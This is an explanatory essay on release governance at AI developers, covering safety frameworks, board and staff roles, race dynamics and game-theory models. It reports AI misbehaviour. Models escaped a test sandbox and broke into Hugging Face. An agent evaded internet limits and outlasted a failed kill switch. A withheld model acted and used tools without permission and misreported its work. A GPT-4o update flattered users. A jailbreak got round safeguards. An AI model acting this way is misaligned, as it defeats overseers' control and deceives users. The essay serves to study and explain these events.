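Skilled staff should, in theory, have more power at an AI developer than at most companies. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues this from supply and demand. One technologist had estimated that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a leading model, and the best-paid researchers earned $5 million or more a year. The essay also acknowledges that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, because executives control the training budgets and others replace those who resign.

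OpenAI's safety teams ran into these limits in 2024. In July 2023 the company set up the Superalignment team to find ways to keep very capable AI under human control, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Later that year it also closed the AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Campbell, who worked there, left after the closure. She testified that staff could look for other jobs in the company, but that she saw none in the work she wanted to do.

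The departures did not stop investors from funding OpenAI. Three senior research and technology executives, including Mira Murati, left in late September, and the company completed its $6.6 billion round the following week. By then only two of its 11 founders still worked there, not counting Greg Brockman, who was on leave.

Employees who resign one at a time, after the decision they object to, give the company little reason to change it. The company has already lost them, and reversing the decision won't bring them back unless they have said what would make them return. The 2023 letter from OpenAI staff was different because nearly all of them signed it, it made a demand, and the signers had jobs waiting at Microsoft.

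The resignations did change some things, however. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the shares of former employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Within days the company said that it would drop the terms. It gave up little by doing so, and keeping them would have made hiring harder. Later that month OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member, and Altman stepped down from it in September. The timing suggests that the departures played some part in this, though it is hard to know how much.

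A far smaller protest by Google's staff achieved more in 2018. The company had signed a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees, less than 5% of the workforce, asked Sundar Pichai to cancel it, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

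Google gave up little revenue by conceding. The contract was worth roughly $9 million, although emails that reporters obtained showed that sales staff hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. If Google had refused, it might have lost researchers whom rivals were eager to hire. The employees also made a specific demand that one executive could grant. They did badly on the agenda test, since most of them learned about the contract only after Google had signed it. On the stopping test, they prevented the renewal but not the work already under way.

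Google staff achieved less when they objected to a more valuable contract. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. The policy that staff had won by protesting in 2018 therefore lasted less than seven years, and executives could reverse it without asking them.

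## Who decides when a model is released?

Google's executives could drop the pledge on weapons because it was only company policy. The rules for releasing a new model are mostly company policy too. Each large developer publishes a safety framework that sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before training, internal use or release can proceed. Most rely on release gates, where a named person or body must approve a model before it moves to the next stage.

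The table shows the published path to release at three developers.

| Developer | Who tests | Who recommends | Who signs | What the board can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, plus outside testers if OpenAI thinks the model warrants them | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | Reverse the decision. Its safety committee can delay a release. |
| Anthropic | Staff and some outside evaluators | Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 rules | Usually it only hears about the decision. It must approve, along with the Trust, if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk. |
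| Google DeepMind | Staff and some outside evaluators | The team that prepares the safety case | Launch Review forum | No published role in individual releases |

### What the frameworks require

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests on a new model and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, then judges whether the model has reached a danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The threshold is "High" if the model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly worse, and "Critical" if it opens a new one. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write another report on the safeguards, and the group can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stricter conditions.

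The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can decide without the group. Under an explicit clause, the group has no power to "filibuster".

This design is defensible because it makes one person clearly responsible, and a panel with a veto might block releases over small doubts. OpenAI also records the group's advice, and employees can ask for a summary, so a chief executive who overruled the group would have to expect colleagues to find out. But the chief executive can decline to reappoint the group's members, so they are not well placed to resist a launch date the chief executive wants.

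The role of OpenAI's board has grown since 2024. OpenAI originally set up its Safety and Security Committee only to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee became independent and gained the authority to delay a release until management had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. Management briefs the committee on the safety tests for major releases.

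Syzov's (2026) Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report goes further and gives the committee the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model. That fits the framework only if "final say" means the last chance to object. Directors can reverse or delay a decision, but a release doesn't need their approval, so it goes ahead even if they never read the report. The framework promises the committee "visibility" into the process, but the clause sets no minimum notice period before a launch.

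OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, has a stricter rule. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless added safeguards reduce the risk enough. The company itself judges what is acceptable. For European purposes, the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks. Material changes to the document go to that board and to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which again does not amount to approval.

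In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee gained a technical expert, former Anthropic trustee Paul Christiano. He also joined the Foundation's board and became a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. Christiano wrote at the time that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. With him, the committee should do better on the knowledge test, but it still depends on staff to evaluate the models. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

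Under Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided whether to release a model. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, added regular Risk Reports, which explain why the company is continuing to develop and deploy its models (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must approve the decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already create.

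This resembles the veto in specified circumstances that Aghion and Tirole suggested. It applies where management's reasoning is most likely to be self-serving, since "others are doing it anyway" is an easy argument to make under commercial pressure. But it does not apply to a release that management considers safe in its own right, and management writes the first draft of that safety judgment. Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). Trustees who are not technical specialists can therefore get a second opinion from someone management did not choose alone.

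Google DeepMind's model releases need approval from an internal body, the Launch Review forum, according to Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026). Models that reach a dangerous capability level also need a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind (2025) committed to making such a model generally available only if the "appropriate corporate governance body" approved its safety case. Later that year, it extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

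Google DeepMind's approval process is stricter on paper than OpenAI's, but the people who make the decision probably all work for Google. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the April update to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), called the new governance section thin and noted the lack of much outside accountability. The process also depends on what counts as general availability. In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, as an "experimental" release and published no safety documentation for about three weeks.

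### OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft

Before OpenAI had a framework, it and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve their most capable models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine with users in India, without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to *The New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 and later confirmed it.

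According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting. Around the same time, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

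The joint board had the right to decide on the India test, but Microsoft made the decision without it. Microsoft has confirmed this, though its confirmation doesn't establish what Altman knew when the directors met. OpenAI's own board had no formal role in the approval, and it could hardly object that the approval was missing when nobody had told it.

The other dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, less than two weeks before the board dismissed Altman. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified by video in the 2026 trial that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided the model did not need to go to the joint board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, whose account did not match Altman's, and she had the model reviewed to be safe. If her testimony was right, the joint board kept its role because she checked.

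Altman's general assurance to the jury that he is honest doesn't settle who said what in one conversation about one model. Murati gave her account under oath, but by then she ran a rival company. Someone may also have misunderstood what the lawyers had said.

The dispute shows that it matters who decides whether a rule applies, because someone who can declare a model exempt doesn't have to persuade anyone that it is safe. OpenAI's current framework has the Safety Advisory Group decide whether a rule applies when there is doubt. This is an improvement, although the chief executive can still decide without the group.

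### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could talk with users in real time, on 13 May 2024. The release was the first big test of the company's Preparedness Framework, published in trial form in December 2023. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that staff had to fit the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. Employees received invitations to a launch party before those tests had begun.

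The case is close to the first version of the 30 May example. Altman or a delegate had the right to decide and the advisory group had the right to advise, but the leaders who chose the date had already determined how much advice the group could give. The board could have reversed the decision, but the independent safety committee did not yet exist, and there is no public sign that directors discussed the schedule.

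Reporters relied on anonymous employees, but OpenAI's reply supports the main facts. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team told the *Post* that the tests had been sufficient but had not been done in the best way, so the company was rethinking its approach.

The compressed schedule weakened the check, but the complete results might well have led to the same launch. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that a fuller analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. However, OpenAI's published assessment put persuasion on the border of "medium", and its framework at the time allowed the release of models rated medium.

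### Good metrics and doubtful testers

A year later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that its own experts had doubts about. The update made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, including about harmful ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later, and on 2 May published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, an unusually frank account of the decision to release it.

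Before the launch, OpenAI had run its standard automated evaluations and a trial of the new version with a small share of users. Both looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the launch checks didn't include a test for flattery. The company chose to rely on the measurements over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

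Part of the problem was that people tend to like flattery, so a trial that records whether users like the new version will count flattery as an improvement. Adding more users to the trial would have made the result more precise without correcting this error. OpenAI had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and thought this might have weakened the signal that had held the flattery in check.

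OpenAI's leaders had the authority to release the update, and someone among them made the decision, but the company wrote only that "we" had decided. The Preparedness Framework probably did not apply, because it covers new frontier models and large jumps in capability in the areas it tracks, and an update that made the model more flattering is neither. The advisory group and the board's committee may therefore have had no reason to review the update, even though it reached a product with about 500 million weekly users.

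OpenAI's account is better evidence than anonymous quotations would be, because an admission that makes a company look bad is usually good evidence of what happened. OpenAI promised afterwards to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when they rest on testers' judgment rather than numbers. Withdrawing the update took only days because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers.

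### The release date during the "code red"

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google had released a strong new model, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. He postponed other projects, including advertising, and told staff that a new reasoning model would follow soon. The Verge then reported that OpenAI had moved up the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in the month. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December.

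*The Wall Street Journal* reported that some employees had asked to delay the release and that executives had gone ahead. The employees reportedly wanted more time to improve the model, so the episode shows who controlled the release date but little about safety. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave a different account on the record, saying that the company had been working on the model for many months and that the code red had helped but was not why it came out that week.

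Simo may be right that the company had prepared the model long before, but it could still have been released a week or two early. The executives had the right to set the date and appear to have chosen it themselves. However, the claim that they moved it rests on unnamed sources, and there is no public evidence that they dropped any safety test. Based on what is known, this is a weaker case than GPT-4o, where the company did not dispute that time had been short.

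### Who decided to hold back Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix such flaws before attackers found them the same way. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* compares this with OpenAI's decision to hold back an early GPT model in 2019.

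Anthropic's safety report on the model stated that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so management had chosen to be stricter than its written rules. Some commentators suspected a more ordinary motive, since Mythos was expensive to run and Anthropic was short of computing power. Safety and these practical concerns could both have favored the restriction.

The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic's trustees had encouraged the restricted release. If the report is right, the trustees, who have no vote on releases, may have influenced a major decision through advice alone. Charters and records of vetoes would not show this kind of influence. But nobody has shown that management wanted a general release and changed its mind, so the report is better evidence that the Trust takes part in such discussions than that it has real authority over them. The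 restriction is not disputed, but the trustees' part in it depends on one newspaper's account.

The American government played a clearer part in the next release. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which is Mythos with safeguards added, to the general public. Three days later the government banned anyone who was not a US citizen from using either model. Anthropic could not tell who was a citizen, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, that let Fable search for security flaws. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models would have given attackers as much help.

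Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had built a system to detect and block such attempts. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The government passes the stopping test because Anthropic disagreed with its decision but still obeyed it. Amazon, which is Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor, seems to have influenced the outcome through what it knew, without having to withhold money or chips.

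OpenAI had met the same authority on 26 June, when it limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, Altman describes a voluntary government review of OpenAI's next model before its release and says, "But we of course did it." Such reviews can reportedly give officials access to a model for up to 30 days, but the White House has not published the rules. A developer that has watched the government take a rival's model offline in three days may feel it has little choice about a voluntary review. The government now has considerable real authority over when the most capable American models are released, and little published law defines the limits of that authority.

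### The pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then found signs that Astra, the model it was about to finish, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both as reasons for slowing down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, in addition to holding back its largest planned run.

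Many Astra-related and cyber-related research projects also stopped until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The decision matched the written rule in the Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development, not only before release, once a model is Critical.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but the rewrite was still under way in August 2026. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* designated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model, and the company released GPT-6 Astra within days. Altman or a delegate therefore decided to release the most dangerous model OpenAI had released while the company was still replacing the rules for such models.

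It is not publicly clear who ordered the August pause. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not continue their work until the training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also briefed reporters. Glaese, Pachocki or Altman may have given the order. The board's role is also unclear. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, had not commented publicly on the incidents by 11 September, and OpenAI did not answer a request for Kolter's view.

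Anthropic did not pause that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports its argument that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that would make such a pause necessary. Anthropic had, however, disclosed break-ins by its own models during tests. Each company judged its own safeguards without having to convince anyone outside.

### The September pause and the model OpenAI did not release

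A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. An AI agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September, probably the same one, in which an automated kill switch failed and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

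OpenAI again refers only to "we" in its statements, and there is no public account of whether the directors approved the pause, asked for it or were only told about it. For those two hours, who had the right to stop the model hardly mattered, because the kill switch did not work. In November, OpenAI described barriers that cut the whole research cluster off from the internet, which should limit what a model can reach if a kill switch fails again.

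On 28 September, while the training pause was in force, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched less than a month earlier. The pause did not affect Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it carried on with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools, without asking permission, and was not always honest about what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that there was a trade-off, since the same model was less inclined to give up on difficult work.

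This is the clearest documented case of safety staff's findings stopping an OpenAI release. As with the GPT-4o update of 2025, staff noticed a fault in the model's behaviour before launch, and the fault fell outside the framework's main categories. In 2025 the company had only testers' impressions of the fault, and it released the update. In 2026 tests showed a measurable decline from the previous model. OpenAI may have acted differently because of better tests, the promise it made after the 2025 update, or a summer of bad publicity.

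The decision was also fairly easy for the business. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman called it part of the "normal course" because the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work. OpenAI kept the underlying model to train further, its previous release was still new, and the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, congruence was high because the safety team's proposal also served the person who had to approve it. The case shows that the gate can work when safety and sales favor the same decision, but not what would happen if a model were dangerous, popular and honest with its users.

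The evidence for the decision and the stated reasons is good, because Jain and Altman spoke on the record and several news organisations agree on the facts. OpenAI has not published who signed the decision. Under the framework, Altman or a delegate had the right to decide. Jain may have been the delegate or may only have explained the decision.

### The gates OpenAI added afterwards

On the day it withheld the model, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that staff complete structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Until then, most formal gates had come after the company had spent the money on training. The guidelines ask for written dissents, in which staff explain how a run might go wrong, and for approval by senior leaders. Mowshowitz lists these leaders as the research lead, the head of safety and the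 chief scientist, and would add the board and some technical staff so that one layer of management does not hold all the vetoes.

OpenAI now requires safety reviews between research, internal use and public release. The reviews cover both the model and the protections around it, and good behaviour counts for more as a model gains access to more systems. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases.

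The new gates require more signatures than the Preparedness Framework did in April 2025, so more people have a chance to refuse. The earlier gates are probably more valuable, because an agent that escapes during training does its damage before anyone votes on a release. However, the reviewers all work for Altman, and the company described its early guidelines as an aspiration. Directors' participation in each review remains optional.

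The White House Accord, which six American companies signed on 29 September, could involve directors earlier. Each company agreed to have an outside party assess its safety practices and to name an independent board committee to receive the results, along with reports from its internal safety team, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The commitments are voluntary, and they give the committee information but not a vote. A report that has not passed through management may be more useful than a vote to a board that can already delay a release, as OpenAI's can.

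David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, including Astra's, doubts that procedures can do enough. He resigned in the week of the accord and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson asks readers to look beyond specific rules or new laws to the companies' culture. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson saw more launches from the inside than almost anyone who has spoken publicly, but he left just as the new gates were being introduced, so his account is strong evidence about the old process and weaker evidence about the new one.

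## Does competition leave developers any choice about safety and timing?

Many people in the AI industry blame competition for the rush that Robinson described at OpenAI. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reports. The statement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to act alone.

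Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. If developers really were in that position, it would hardly matter whether a board, a trust or a founder with 80% of the votes held formal authority over a release, because each would make the same decision.

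### The argument that the race decides

The argument has four steps:

1. A developer that delays loses ground to its rivals.
2. It cannot win that ground back.
3. A less careful rival will then lead.
4. So holding back does no good.

Delay probably makes a developer lose ground to competitors, but the developer can limit the loss by delaying one thing and carrying on with the rest. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. Smaller research runs continued, and according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*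 (2026), Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Holding back a finished model costs sales, but it need not slow research much, since the developer's own staff can go on using the model.

The record so far suggests that a developer that falls behind can recover. Mowshowitz writes that the practical quality of Anthropic's models slipped relative to its rivals' in the third quarter of 2026, and he thought the company's growth was probably picking up again in the fourth. The stronger argument that lost ground stays lost is about the future. If AI models do most of the research that produces the next models, a small lead could grow by itself. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*,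 a critical commentary on Anthropic, reports an outside estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay used to. Amodei, however, calls recursive self-improvement with no human involvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", so the strongest reason to avoid short delays may be a goal that he thinks no company should pursue.

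Every developer can say that a less careful rival would take its place, but they can't all be right. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training while Anthropic, which had the more cautious reputation, insisted that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. People usually have China in mind as the rival. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they draw on would be less capable. That argument doesn't address competition between American companies. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next training run.

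Holding back may still do good even if the other steps of the argument hold. Two dangerous models on the market are usually worse than one. The organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April had two months to fix security flaws before Anthropic released a version to everyone, and those repairs are useful whoever leads later. A delay may also change what rivals do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first.

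### Why more rivals and more information can make a race less safe

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016). In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

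A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the team gains εse/µ. Against this, it runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

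s = µ/(en),

and if that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. An extra team lowers s because each team now wins less often, and so it less often bears the cost of its own recklessness.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, worked out from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
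|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information makes things worse because teams can see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can win only by skimping on precautions. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. It sets its safety level at s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because if it were any more cautious, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own precautions.

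There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than skimping on safety, extra teams make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that skimps. When µ and enmity are both low, the race can also be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

The model has one race and one winner, whereas AI developers sell competing models side by side and replace them every few months. The model therefore probably makes coming second look worse than it is. On the other hand, every team in the model takes the full harm of a disaster into account, while companies may count only their own losses, which would make them more reckless. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as something people can reduce, for example by merging projects or agreeing on common aims. With five teams, halving enmity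 cuts the risk by between a third and two-thirds, as the last row shows. In the model, competition does not force a developer to be reckless if it minds losing little enough.

### What one number does to the argument

A simpler game shows how much depends on what a developer loses by delaying. Two developers, A and B, each have a new model that needs more testing. Each can hold it or ship it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

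| | B holds | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A ships | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by shipping and 3 by holding. If B ships, A gets 2 by shipping and 1 by holding. So A does better by shipping whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both ship and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held.

Now suppose that a developer that holds while its rival ships gets 2.5 instead of 1. A should still ship if B holds, but if B ships, A now does better by holding. A should therefore ship only if it thinks the chance that B will ship is below two-thirds. With these payoffs, expecting a rival to release is a reason to wait, although it is usually given as a reason not to.

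Whether the figure is nearer to 1 or to 2.5 depends partly on whether customers will wait a few weeks or sign a year's contract with someone else. It also depends on whether pausing helps the company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. The head of safety systems and several other senior people had already gone. A developer that counts only lost sales will therefore overestimate what it loses by waiting.

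Changing that one number does not get both developers to hold, because shipping alone still has a payoff of 4, compared with 3 if both hold. Both might hold if they play the original game repeatedly and each holds for as long as the other does. A developer that breaks this arrangement gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so it should keep to the arrangement if it cares about each round at least half as much as the one before.

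This works only if each developer can see what the other is doing, and training runs, unlike releases, are not public. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts.

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

Developers have written the race argument into their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a section on "marginal risk" to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this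 as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The reasoning is that a rival's reckless release raises the risk to everyone, which limits how much good OpenAI's own precautions can do.

These conditions are stricter than a plain right to match the competition, and the public announcement would let outsiders see when OpenAI relied on the clause. But the minimum can still fall, because if the least careful developer weakens its safeguards further, OpenAI can weaken its own and still be the more protective of the two. OpenAI also makes all of these findings itself.

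The framework also allows a similar result less conspicuously. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models, and nobody has to announce that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticized how the framework handles the level of assurance and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change.

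### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*) if it could not keep up with its safety procedures. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause mainly because of a collective action problem, one that no developer can solve by acting alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore made the change because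 of what it expected to happen, not because a rival had forced it.

Anthropic's announcement also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals. The company had often been unable to tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest security standard Anthropic might have needed as "currently not possible". Anthropic also wrote that it had put its existing safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs". It worried that the next level would cost far more, but it had not yet paid those costs.

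Two researchers writing for GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, set out the criticisms. Without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because publishing a report that admits to high risk will attract much less attention than breaking a promise. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them. If only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

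The same researchers mildly favoured the change. A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean stopping. They preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. This is a fair defence of the new wording, but it means the old promise was weaker than most readers thought.

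Version 3.0 kept some commitments that depend on rivals:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until it does at least as well.
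- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more, it will try hard to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The clause about having a lead resembles the strongest team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is only as safe as its lead allows. Developers are usually somewhere between these cases, with several rivals close behind and no proof of how careful those rivals are. Anthropic has not promised any delay in that situation.

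### Slowing down together

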